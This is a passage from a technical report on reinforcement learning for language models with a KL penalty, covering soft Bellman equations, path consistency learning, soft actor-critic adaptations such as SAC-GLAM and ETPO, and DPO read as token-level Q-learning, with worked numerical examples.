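where s′ is the state after the token and V is 0 once the response has ended. The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy has the largest Q-value in place of the second line. The log-sum-exp is a softened maximum: for n options, it lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus β log n, so it becomes the plain maximum as β goes to zero.

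When a decision process may never end, a proof also has to show that the equations have a single solution. For text, this follows directly because every response ends and the solution can be calculated backward from the end. The full calculation is still impossible because it would have to cover every possible text.

(Many papers leave β log π_ref out of Q. The policy is then π_ref exp((Q − V)/β), with the same V.)

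### Two tokens, four responses

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model gives each token a probability of one half at each step. The response AA has a reward of 1, AB has a reward of 0, and BA and BB each have a reward of 0.6.

Take β = 0.5 and start with the second token. After A, the options have rewards of 1 and 0, so

V(A) = 0.5 log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 0.717.

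After B, both options give 0.6, so V(B) = 0.6. At the start,

V(start) = 0.5 log(½ exp(0.717/0.5) + ½ exp(0.6/0.5)) = 0.662.

The probability that the first token is A is ½ exp((0.717 − 0.662)/0.5) = 0.558. After A, the probability of a second A is 0.881, so the probability of AA is 0.492. The table gives the full solution for this β and for a larger one.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 0.717 | 0.562 |
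| V(B) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| V(start) | 0.662 | 0.581 |
| Probability that the first token is A | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| Probability of a second A after A | 0.881 | 0.622 |
| Probability of AA | 0.492 | 0.308 |
| Probability of AB | 0.067 | 0.187 |
| Probability of BA, and of BB | 0.221 | 0.252 |

With the larger β, B becomes the likelier first token, even though neither the rewards nor the reference model has changed.

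The prefix A can lead to the best response or the worst, and the reference model chooses between them with equal probability. The policy can make the best response more likely, but it incurs a penalty for departing from the reference model. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of the second A to 0.881. This gives an expected reward of 0.881 and a penalty of 0.164, for a net value of 0.717. At β = 2, the same shift would incur a penalty of 0.656 and leave a net value of only 0.225. The optimal probability is then 0.622, which gives a net value of 0.562. After the prefix B, both endings are equally good, so the policy can follow the reference model without penalty and receive 0.6.

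As β increases, the soft value of a prefix falls from about the reward of its best continuation, which the policy can steer towards with little penalty when β is small, to about the average reward of its continuations under the reference model. For A these limits are 1 and 0.5, and V(A) drops below the safe option's 0.6 when β exceeds about 1.2. When β is large, V is close to the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β. Variation among the continuations raises the soft value because the policy can choose among them. For A at β = 2, the approximation gives 0.5 + 0.25/4 = 0.5625, almost exactly the true value.

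It also matters which kind of value goes into the exponent. Zhang points out that ordinary values leave out the later KL charges and so generally lead to a different policy. The example shows how much this can matter at β = 0.5:

| Value used for each first token | A | B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward if the reference model continues | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.450 |
| Reward of the best continuation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.690 |
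| Soft value | 0.717 | 0.6 | 0.558 |

The first row is a valid update, one step of policy mirror descent, and Zhang builds a critic-free algorithm on it. But this update moves the policy away from A, while the policy that solves the full objective favours A.

### The same optimum as for whole responses

The previous section left open whether choosing token by token and choosing a whole response at once lead to the same best policy. Under this objective they do. By the solution above, the probability of each token is

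π*(aₜ|sₜ) = π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) exp((rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))/β).

Multiply these over all the tokens of a response. The reference probabilities multiply to π_ref(y|x), and the rewards in the exponent add up to R. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the sum of advantages, and the value at the end is zero. This leaves

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β) / exp(V(x)/β).

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the denominator must be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β) over all of them. If we treat each complete response as a single action, as in a contextual bandit, the one-token argument still applies and gives the same policy. In the example, the probability of AA is ¼e² divided by the sum of the four terms, or 1.847/3.757 = 0.492, the same as before.

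DPO's derivation starts from this whole-response formula. The formula also explains why, at β = 2 in the table, B is the likelier first token but AA is the likeliest response. B's probability is split evenly between two endings, while most of A's goes to AA. A decoder that always took the likeliest next token would therefore start with B and miss AA.

The formula also gives each soft value a direct meaning:

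V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β)],

where the average is over the ways the reference model might continue from s. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive the same expression by treating the best policy as a probability distribution to sample from. In principle, a trainer could estimate V by sampling many continuations. In practice, when β is small, a few rare successes dominate the average, and a sample without any of them gives an estimate that is far too low.

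When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by e^(1/β). If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the best policy is right 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, which makes the factor e⁵⁰⁰. The best policy is then correct practically every time on any problem the reference model has a realistic chance of solving. Their trained models still got most problems wrong on a hard competition exam, so training can end far from the best policy.

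Among equally good responses, the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions. If the reference model writes one correct proof three times as often as another, the best policy does too. The penalty preserves the reference model's variety among good answers but doesn't add to it.

The equivalence can fail when some of the text comes from outside the model. Take the earlier search query, with a 60% chance of a useful result worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of one worth 0.3. Applying the whole-response formula to the complete transcript at β = 0.5 would raise the chance of the useful result to 83%, but no policy can change that chance. The formula would also value the query at 0.736 instead of 0.66, because it gives extra value to variation in the results, when only variation the policy controls should receive it. Zhang makes this point with a similar counterexample. The token-by-token equations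 remain correct if V(s′) is averaged over the possible results before it enters Q.

### The consistency equation

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and rearranging gives

V(s) − V(s′) = r(s, a) − β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

This is the consistency equation. Here it is for every step of the example at β = 0.5:

| State and next token | V(s) − V(s′) | Reward | β log(π*/π_ref) | Reward minus log-ratio term |
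|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, then A | 0.662 − 0.717 = −0.055 | 0 | 0.055 | −0.055 |
| Start, then B | 0.662 − 0.600 = 0.062 | 0 | −0.062 | 0.062 |
| A, then A | 0.717 − 0 = 0.717 | 1 | 0.283 | 0.717 |
| A, then B | 0.717 − 0 = 0.717 | 0 | −0.717 | 0.717 |
| B, then either | 0.600 − 0 = 0.600 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 |

The equation holds for every token, good or bad. Writing B after A gets no reward, but the best policy makes that token so unlikely that the log-ratio term makes up the whole difference. Ordinary values satisfy a similar relation only on average over the tokens the policy might choose.

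Rearranging the formula for π* shows that β log(π*/π_ref) equals the reward plus the change in soft value. With ordinary values in place of soft ones, this quantity is the token's advantage from the previous section. We can therefore compute each token's credit from its probabilities under π* and π_ref. For the response AA, the two terms are 0.055 and 0.283. They add up to 0.338, which equals the reward (1) minus V(start). *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the general identity and warns that it holds only for the optimal policy. The log-ratio between two arbitrary models need not measure value.

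The definition of V also affects the equation. *VIMPO* (2026) builds a training method on a version with an extra term, β times the KL divergence in state s, because its V doesn't subtract the charge for the token about to be chosen. Starting from a value for the prompt, it then works forward through the response, computing each state's value from the log-ratios without a learned critic. (A later section covers the related idea of reading a model's logits as Q-values.)

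Wang and colleagues use the same mathematics to interpret the reference model as the best maximum-entropy policy for some earlier reward, with the same weight β on entropy. If so, by the consistency equation, β log π_ref summed over a response would equal that earlier reward minus a constant. Training with a KL penalty would then amount to maximising the old and new rewards together.

A pretrained or fine-tuned language model learned by imitation, so this is an idealisation. Wang and colleagues found that it can fail even for simulated robots, whose original reward they knew. Giving log π_ref and the entropy separate weights raised the combined score from 4,019 to 5,568 on one robot and from 3,864 to 4,401 on another, and made little difference on the third. But the second robot's original policy scored 5,134 before further training, so both versions made it worse.

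### Path consistency learning

If the best policy satisfies an equation at every step, we can look for that policy by reducing the error in the equation. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach as path consistency learning. The paper uses plain entropy, but the method still applies when the reward includes β log π_ref.

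It trains two networks, a policy π and a value estimate V. For any stretch of text from state sᵢ to state sⱼ, the consistency error is

C = V(sⱼ) − V(sᵢ) + Σ ( r − β log(π/π_ref) ),

with the sum running over the tokens in between. The loss is ½C². If C is positive, the stretch turned out better than the current estimates implied. The update then makes its tokens more likely, raises the value at its start and lowers the value at its end. If C is negative, each change goes the other way.

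For example, suppose training starts with the policy equal to the reference model and a starting value of 0.55, the average reward. The full response AA has an error of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so both of its tokens become more likely. AB has an error of −0.55, so its tokens become less likely. At the optimum, the error is zero for all four responses.

A zero error everywhere guarantees that the policy is optimal. For text, the proof is short:

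1. Suppose some policy π and values V satisfy the consistency equation for every state and token, with V = 0 at the end.
2. Solving the equation for the policy gives π(a|s) = exp((r + β log π_ref + V(s′) − V(s))/β).
3. The probabilities in each state add up to 1. This forces V(s) to equal β log Σ exp((r + β log π_ref + V(s′))/β), which is the soft Bellman equation.
4. At the last token V(s′) is zero, so V(s) is correct there. It is then correct one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. With the right values, the formula in step 2 is the best policy.

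Nachum and colleagues prove the same for problems that may never end, using a discount factor below 1.

Training can use stored responses without importance weights because the equation holds for every token, including poor choices, no matter which policy chose it, and because V is the value under the best policy, which stays the same throughout training. For example, the response AB earns no reward, so a multi-step version of ordinary Q-learning would lower its estimate of the start's value. In the consistency equation, the low probability of AB under the best policy adds back 0.662, which is exactly the value of the start.

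But the stored responses have to cover the alternatives. Suppose the data in the example contain only AA and BA. A policy that writes A first with probability 0.690 and then picks the second token at random satisfies every equation from those two responses, if V(A) = 1 and V(start) = 0.839. It is still wrong, because after A it writes the worthless B half the time. Yuan and colleagues prove that a related method can approach the best policy using data from any source, provided the model can represent the solution. Their bound gets worse as the data become less representative of what the candidate policies would write.

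The length of the stretch is also a choice. If it covers the whole response, the error is R − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which needs only one value per prompt. If it covers one token, every prefix needs a value. Both versions have the same perfect solution, but Zhang shows that their gradients differ before training reaches it, because the whole-response version squares the sum of the token errors, while the one-token version sums their squares.

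Nachum and colleagues first tested path consistency learning in small experiments, on a synthetic decision tree of depth 20 and on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding strings of symbols. The policy for the string tasks was a small recurrent network. Path consistency learning did about as well as A3C, a standard actor-critic method, on several of the simpler tasks and clearly better on the harder ones. It beat a form of Q-learning on all of them. Adding just ten expert demonstrations to the stored data improved results considerably on the hardest tasks, without any correction for their source. The tree is the task most like text generation because its branches never rejoin, but it has only two actions at each step and a reward on every edge.

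Zhao and colleagues derive the same loss for language models from importance weights. At each step, the consistency error divided by β is the logarithm of a weight that compares the policy with the ideal distribution, so an error of zero means no correction is needed. Random text from outside the model, such as a search result, causes a problem here too. The consistency equation then holds only on average, and the squared error on a single sample includes noise from that text. As a result, the loss stays above zero even for the best policy, and minimising it can distort the values. This problem doesn't arise when the model writes all the text itself.

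## How does soft actor-critic work, and what must change for text?

Path consistency learning searches for the best soft policy by reducing the error in a single equation. Soft actor-critic instead alternates between estimating the soft values of actions under the current policy and moving the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

Soft actor-critic comes from robotics. *Soft Actor-Critic* introduced the algorithm in January 2018, and in December Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) gave it its now-standard form in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. They objected that on-policy methods such as PPO need fresh experience for nearly every update, and that earlier off-policy methods were unstable and needed careful tuning.

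### The algorithm, step by step

The original algorithm uses an entropy bonus with weight α and no reference model. It trains one policy, π, and two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic. One round goes as follows:

1. Let the policy act, and add the state, action, reward and next state to a replay buffer, a large store of past steps.
2. Draw a batch of steps from the buffer and compute a target for each, y = r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) over actions a′ from the current policy, with Q the smaller of the two copies' estimates. Update each critic to reduce ½(Q(s, a) − y)².
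3. Update the policy to reduce the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) over its own actions, with Q the smaller of the two critics' estimates.
4. Update α to reduce α(H(π) − H_target), where H_target is the lowest average entropy the trainer wants.
5. Move each copy a small fraction of the way towards its critic.

The loss in step 3 equals α KL(π‖p) minus a term that doesn't depend on the policy, where p is exp(Q/α) divided by its sum over actions. The update therefore pulls the policy towards p. The formula for p is the same as the one for the best policy in the previous section, except that Q is now the value under the current policy. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with exact tables in place of neural networks, no update lowers the soft value of any action, and alternating the steps converges to the best policy.

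Suppose the critics assign Q-values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to the tokens 42, 48 and 36, the policy gives them their original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and α is 0.2. The soft value of the state is the average Q-value under the policy, 0.63, plus 0.2 times the entropy of 0.83, or about 0.80. With no discount and no immediate reward, this is the critics' target for the previous token. The policy's target is a probability of 0.965 for 42 and 0.018 for each wrong token. If the policy matched this target, the soft value would rise to 0.91.

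### What each part guards against

Soft actor-critic needs less experience because it reuses past steps from a replay buffer. Each stored step records only that action a in state s led to reward r and state s′. The algorithm estimates the value of everything after s′ from the critics and the current policy, so the step stays valid when the policy changes and needs no importance weight. Trained this way, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real time, without simulation.

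Entropy keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of acting. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) compared the algorithm with a deterministic version on a simulated humanoid. The deterministic version's results varied widely across random seeds, while the entropy version's were much more consistent.

The second critic limits overestimation. A policy trained to prefer actions with high estimates will also favour actions the critic overvalues, and the inflated values then enter the next targets. Two separately trained critics are less likely to overvalue the same action, so using the smaller estimate reduces this error. Haarnoja and colleagues could train a policy with one critic even on the humanoid task, but using two made learning much faster on the harder tasks.

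The copies steady the targets, which would otherwise shift every time a critic changed. In the original experiments, each update moved the copies 0.5% of the way toward the critics. Much larger fractions could make training unstable, and much smaller ones made it slow.

The December version added automatic tuning of α. Before that, researchers had to tune the reward scale separately for each task, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α. If rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost random, and if they were too large, it quickly became nearly deterministic and stopped exploring. Automatic tuning raises α when the policy's entropy, averaged over states, is below a target and lowers α when it is above. Because the target applies to the average, the policy can be nearly deterministic in some states and more random in others.

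### Discrete actions

A robot's joint can turn by any amount, so the original algorithm has to estimate averages over actions from samples. It also needs a device called the reparameterisation trick, which writes each sampled action as a function of random noise so that gradients can pass through it. Christodoulou (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*, adapted the algorithm to a finite list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. The critic outputs a value for every action at once, the policy outputs every probability, and the averages become exact sums:

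V(s) = Σ π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)).

The policy and α losses change in the same way, which removes the sampling noise and the need for the trick.

Christodoulou tested this on 20 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of training and five runs per game, against a strong method called Rainbow. The new version scored higher on ten games, with a median difference of −1%. Rainbow's settings had been tuned extensively, while the new version's had not been tuned. Christodoulou judged the two "roughly competitive", but on seven games the new version did worse than random play. Its largest gain, more than 4,000%, came on a game where Rainbow scored 0.1. The new version's five runs on that game had a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 9.9, about what you would get if one run scored 22 and the other four scored nothing.

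Later papers also find the discrete version weak, but they give different causes. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) attributes the weakness to unstable policies and Q-values that are too low. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates would make the Q-values even lower. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, trace most of the problem to the entropy term in the critic's target. They removed that term, kept the one in the policy's loss, and got much better scores across 20 Atari games without a second critic.

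This doesn't fit the theory well, because a critic without future entropy no longer leads to the policy that solves the maximum-entropy objective. It also conflicts with the robot experiments of Wang and colleagues in the previous section, where counting future entropy helped on two of three robots. The size of the accumulated bonus may explain the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same bonus at every step totals 100 times its size, which can outweigh the occasional points in a game. In an undiscounted response of 1,000 tokens, it would total 1,000 times its size.

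### Which original choices still stand

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, kept the policy loss fixed and compared six other critic designs with the standard one. They ran each design with many randomly drawn settings on 14 control and game tasks, half with continuous actions and half with discrete ones, for about 27,000 training runs in total. The designs varied in three ways:

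- *What the critic learns.* Two designs learned soft advantages from single steps, which made no improvement. Subtracting the same number from every Q-value in a state leaves the policy update unchanged, so the only possible gain was that advantages might be easier to learn.
- *How far ahead the target looks.* The standard target uses one real reward and then relies on the critic. A λ-return averages targets that use one, two, three or more real rewards, with less weight on the longer ones. Within the ranges tested, looking further ahead didn't help.
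- *Whether the critic learns from stored experience.* On discrete tasks, the multi-step designs without a replay buffer lost about a third of the standard algorithm's best score. On continuous tasks, a λ-return critic trained on stored sequences was the best design of all, even though it made no correction for the age of the data.

No design beat the original on discrete tasks, the kind closest to text. On continuous tasks, the best design was also fairly easy to tune. With a single setting for every task, it lost about 14% of its best score, compared with 17.5% for the original and 38% for PPO. Kleuker and colleagues centred their search on settings tuned for the original, which favours the original. The designs with stored sequences also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so replay may not explain all of their improvement.

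The evidence therefore supports the replay buffer and one-step Q-values well, at least for discrete actions. The case for two critics is weaker, since the advantage designs matched the original on discrete tasks without a second critic. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recent systems for continuous control that use one critic, the smaller of two critics' estimates, or the average of several. Haarnoja and colleagues dropped the separate network for V within the year, because the critics and the policy already determine V.

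### What becomes easier with text

For a language model, the natural starting point is Christodoulou's version with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. This replaces α with β and adds β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward.

A language model already computes the probability of every possible next token at every position of a stored response in one pass. A critic with an output for each token can compute all the Q-values the same way, so the soft value of each prefix can be calculated exactly by summing over all possible next tokens.

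Because the transitions are also known, the replay buffer can store a 1,000-token response and its reward as one record instead of 1,000. The trainer can also estimate the value of a state the model never visited, by appending a different token and running the critic.

Replay would save more time in text generation than in robotics, because long responses are slow to generate. The one-step critic target also avoids the importance weights that make old responses hard to use.

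### What becomes harder

The exact sum is less of an advantage than it looks because most of the Q-values in it have no direct training target. For a 1,000-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000, the critic produces 100 million Q-values, but the stored response provides targets for only 1,000 of them. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions and tries each one many times, whereas a language model's critic must estimate the value of nearly every token from its training on other tokens and texts.

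When the critic estimates so many values, some will be far too high. Suppose its errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most overestimated of 18 actions will be overestimated by about 0.18, and the most overestimated of 100,000 by about 0.44. Taking the smaller of two independent critics' estimates reduces the 0.44 to about 0.28. The KL penalty gives stronger protection because it weights each token by its reference probability, which an entropy bonus alone does not do. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.44 multiplies a token's weight in the policy's target by about 80, so a token with a reference probability of one in a million stays below one in ten thousand.

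The anchor matters even more at the start of training, when the language model already generates good text but the critic is untrained. If the critic outputs zero for every token, exp(Q/α) is the same for all of them, and the original update pulls the model towards choosing tokens uniformly at random. With a KL penalty and an estimated future reward of zero, the policy's target is the reference model, so the update does no harm. But a new critic is more likely to output small random numbers than exact zeros, and these can still damage the model when β is small.

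A reward at the end of a response also takes many updates to affect the values of early tokens. One-step training first changes the value of the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the prompt. If the target copies of the critic move 0.5% of the way towards it at each update, each step back takes about 200 updates. If the critic learned nothing about one position from another, the signal would need around 200,000 updates to cross 1,000 tokens. A neural network generalises, so the real delay should be shorter, but one-step targets are still poorly suited to long responses.

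Entropy targets need rethinking too. Christodoulou set the target at 98% of the maximum. For 100,000 tokens, that is as much randomness as a uniform choice among about 79,000 of them, and no readable text comes from such a policy. (A later section covers entropy tuning for language models.)

The most obvious obstacle is size. The walking robot's networks had two hidden layers of 256 units each, so keeping five of them took almost no memory. If each network is based on a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy, two critics and a copy of each critic have 35 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 70 GB, or 84 GB with a reference model. Training the policy and two critics requires additional memory several times the size of those three networks.

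### SAC-GLAM: choosing among commands

*SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024), a direct adaptation of soft actor-critic to language models, avoids most of these problems by keeping the actions few and the critic small. It trains Flan-T5-base, a model with about 250 million parameters, to act in a text world called Playground-Text. The model reads a goal, such as "Grow green mouse then grow blue rose", and a list of six objects. It can go to an object, grasp it or release it, with about eight possible commands in all. Among other rules, plants need water and animals need water or food. The reward is 1 for completing the goal and 0 otherwise. There are 8,470 possible goals, most of them with two parts.

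The policy chooses among the available commands rather than generating free text. The language model computes the probability of each command's tokens, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities over the commands. The critic is a small network with two layers of 1,024 units on top of the language model's last layer.

To protect the model from the untrained critic, Gaven and colleagues first trained the critic alone for a while. They also looked for ways to make it learn faster. In a simplified world, with two runs per design, two choices worked best:

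- The critic read the prompt together with one command and output one value, which means a separate pass for every command.
- The critic's training also adjusted the language model's own weights, despite the risk to its abilities.

The separate passes are affordable with eight commands but not with 100,000 tokens, so this design doesn't carry over to token-by-token writing.

Targets with three real rewards worked better than one-step targets, but targets with five made training unstable. A smaller buffer, which holds fewer old responses, made training more stable. The results of Kleuker and colleagues, whose stored sequences ran to at least 32 steps, were more favourable to long targets.

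SAC-GLAM was compared with PPO using the same language model. Over 400,000 steps and four runs, it reached a given success rate in fewer steps but took more hours because it updated the model far more often. Gaven and colleagues then added hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt with a goal it achieved by accident. If the agent was supposed to grow the rose but only picked it up, the buffer also stores the attempt as a success at "grasp the rose". This further reduced the number of steps and brought the training time down to PPO's. PPO can't use relabeled attempts directly because it learns only from what the current policy did for its current goal. The strongest result therefore comes more from relabeling, which the replay buffer makes possible, than from the soft objective.

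The entropy bonus seems to have played a small part. Without hindsight replay, the target entropy was 0, and the entropy of a finite set of actions can't go below 0. The tuning rule can then only lower α, so it gradually removes the bonus. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which uses SAC-GLAM to train an agent that picks goals by how much it expects to learn from them, set the target at −0.125, which has the same effect. It kept the critic's warm-up, with only ten updates.

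### ETPO: from commands to tokens

When the commands can't be listed in advance, the values have to apply to tokens. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ETPO for this purpose. The agent writes a short program, runs it and sees the outcome, so a whole program is one action in the environment. With a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and programs of up to 256 tokens, there are about 10¹¹⁵³ possible programs, too many to value one by one.

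ETPO gives every token a soft Q-value. In this report's notation, the update for a token w inside a program is

Q(s, w) ← β log π_ref(w|s) + V(s′),

and for the program's last token it is

Q(s, w) ← r + β log π_ref(w|s) + γV(s′),

where V(s) = Σ π(w|s) (Q(s, w) − β log π(w|s)). The reward and the discount appear only at the end of a program.

These updates give the same values as treating each program as one action would. The previous section proved this equivalence for the best policy on a single response, and ETPO's version also covers a series of programs with discounting between them.

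The policy update is the one from soft actor-critic: it moves the language model's probabilities towards the normalised exp(Q/β) at each token. ETPO keeps a replay buffer and a slowly changing copy of the critic, but has only one critic and a fixed β. The critic starts as a copy of the language model, on the reasoning that the model's output already expresses a preference among tokens. (The next section asks whether a separate critic is necessary at all.)

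The test used CodeLlama-7B, a language model for programming, to write machine-learning code for 14 small datasets. The reward was −1 if the program crashed. Otherwise, it was the resulting classifier's ROC AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. After a crash, the model was given the error message and could try again, up to a limit of five steps. The table gives the best score found within 500 interactions, averaged over the datasets.

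| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, no training | 0.7965 |
| GPT-4, no training | 0.7973 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.8005 |
| ETPO with a 0.99 discount on every token | 0.8015 |
| ETPO with only one attempt at each program | 0.8037 |
| ETPO | 0.8090 |

ETPO did at least as well as PPO on all 14 datasets, but the average gain of 0.0085 is small. More than a third of it comes from one dataset of 125 examples, where the score rose from 0.883 to 0.929 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Each score is also for the best of many programs, so we can infer little from it about a typical one. Wen and colleagues also tracked the average reward during training on four of the datasets. PPO's reward improved faster at first and then became unstable, while ETPO's rose slowly and ended higher. They attribute ETPO's slow start to its reward signal moving back one token at a time,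 which is the weakness of one-step targets described above.

Discounting every token penalises long programs, just as it does long commands, and it removed most of the advantage over PPO. Training did little damage to the model's general language ability. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.1% on samples of code, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers.

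The comparison can't show that the soft critic caused the gain, because ETPO differed from the PPO baseline in two ways. It used token-level values, whereas the baseline gave every token in a program the same credit, and it used soft actor-critic's updates. In their work on household commands, Wen and colleagues split actions into tokens in the same way but used PPO with an ordinary critic. Comparing that method with ETPO would separate the two effects better than either study's baseline does.

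### What has followed

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues described actor-critic methods of this type as unexplored for language models. They said existing methods, like PPO, use the critic only to reduce noise and never train the policy directly on the critic's Q-values. They overlooked SAC-GLAM and ETPO, but they fairly described how developers train large general-purpose models.

Later work has mostly taken individual parts of the algorithm:

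- *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the soft objective and learns from old and foreign responses. On programming contests, it preserved more variety than PPO and was more likely to solve a problem in ten attempts.
- *Divide and Conquer* (2025) trains agents on stored data, with a bootstrapped critic that values whole sentences and a policy that writes tokens. The policy learns by imitating stored actions, with more weight on those the critic rates highly.
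- *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) keeps off-policy learning but replaces the numerical critic with written evaluations. One language model acts, predicts what will happen next, judges the prediction and revises its action.
- *S3AC* (2026), despite its name, is closer to PPO. It trains a critic for long mathematical-style reasoning directly on the final reward of +1 or −1, without bootstrapping, and uses the critic's values to compute advantages and choose prompts.

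The choice in S3AC avoids the slow journey of the reward through thousands of tokens, but gives up the one-step target that lets soft actor-critic reuse old responses without correction. SAC-GLAM and ETPO never had to face that trade-off at full size. SAC-GLAM's agent acted in short commands, and ETPO's received a reward at least every 256 tokens, whereas a reasoning model may write tens of thousands before it receives one. (DQO, which a later section covers, applies a form of soft actor-critic to complete stored responses.)

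## Can the language model serve as its own critic?

A critic for text must score every possible next token, and a language model already does this when it computes its logits. The optimal soft policy, exp((Q − V)/β), is a softmax of Q/β, just as a language model's policy is a softmax of its logits. If the logits could also serve as Q-values, training would not need the separate critics that make soft actor-critic so large.

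### Every model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. The argument starts from the logits and works back to the reward:

1. Take any model with logits ℓ(s, a). Call L(s) = log Σ exp(ℓ(s, a)) the level of the logits in state s, since it rises by c when every logit in the state rises by c.
2. Set Q(s, a) = βℓ(s, a) and V(s) = βL(s), with V = 0 once the response has ended. Then exp((Q − V)/β) is the model's own policy.
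3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the reward: r(s, a) = βℓ(s, a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V(s′).
4. For this reward, Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so these are the optimal soft Q-values and the model is the best policy.

The reward in step 3 is chosen to make the model optimal, so it may not be a reward that anybody wants. A network with random weights is optimal for some reward, and so is a model that always gets 17 × 6 wrong. An ordinary critic's values can show that a policy is poor, but a policy's own logits can't, because reading them as values always makes the policy look optimal. The theorem is therefore about what logits can represent, and training still has to make them match the intended reward.

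The logits also don't determine which tokens carry the reward, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes Q, V and the implied reward but not the softmax. In the earlier two-token example with β = 0.5, the reference model gives A and B a probability of one half at every step. Suppose its logits are 0 and 0 at the prompt and after A, but 3 and 3 after B. Step 3, applied to the reference model itself, gives a reward of 0 for starting with A and −1.5 for starting with B. The second token then gets 0.35 after A and 1.85 after B. The higher logits after B shift 1.5 of reward from the first token to the second, but all four responses still have the same total, 0.35, so the −1.5 doesn't indicate whether B is a bad choice.

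The log-ratio β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) avoids this ambiguity because shifts cancel. It is zero for every token here. By the consistency equation, the log-ratio equals the token's soft advantage under the implied reward.

### DPO as Q-learning

Summing the consistency equation over a response gives its total reward: V(x) plus the sum of β log(π/π_ref) over its tokens, where x is the prompt. If two responses answer the same prompt, V(x) cancels when we compare them. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

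P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). DPO's loss is the average of −log P over the recorded preferences. For the best policy in the two-token example, the log-ratio terms add up to 0.338 for AA and −0.662 for AB. They differ by 1, the true difference in reward.

DPO's original derivation treated the whole response as one action and reached the same loss. In the token-level version, each token's log-ratio can also be interpreted as an estimate of its soft advantage. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that for any token-level reward, some policy has log-ratios that imply the same preferences and the same best policy. How close training gets to that policy depends on the comparisons in the data.

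Their evidence for token-level credit is a demonstration with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. One post asked whether to negotiate a job offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. They took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250,000 and the position to a management one, then computed every token's log-ratio. The tokens for the false salary and position stood out, while the others hardly changed. This is encouraging because the training data compared only whole summaries, but these are gross errors in a few chosen examples. A proper test would plant many errors of varying subtlety and count how often the lowest log-ratio falls on them.

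The second experiment concerns search. Some systems improve a model's output by exploring several continuations and keeping those with high values under a separate value function. Substituting the consistency equation into that search objective reduces it to V(x) plus β times the log-probability of the text under the best policy. Searching for high value is then the same as searching for likely text, which needs no value function. Beam search does this by keeping the k most likely partial responses at each step. In the two-token example at β = 2, two beams would keep both A and B after the first token and so find the most likely response, AA. Choosing only the most likely token at each step misses it.

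On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, searching with five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summary by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues see this as over-optimization of a flawed learned reward. It is a practical case of "some reward" differing from the intended one, since a wider search guided by the model's implied values produced summaries that the judge preferred less often.

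The token-level view also explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. Over tokens sampled from the reference model, the β-scaled log-ratio of the policy to the reference averages −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has changed. Practitioners commonly build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so these are roughly the responses it generates, and their probability has to fall on average. The lost probability goes to other responses, including some that nobody has rated.

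### Three faults in plain soft Q-learning

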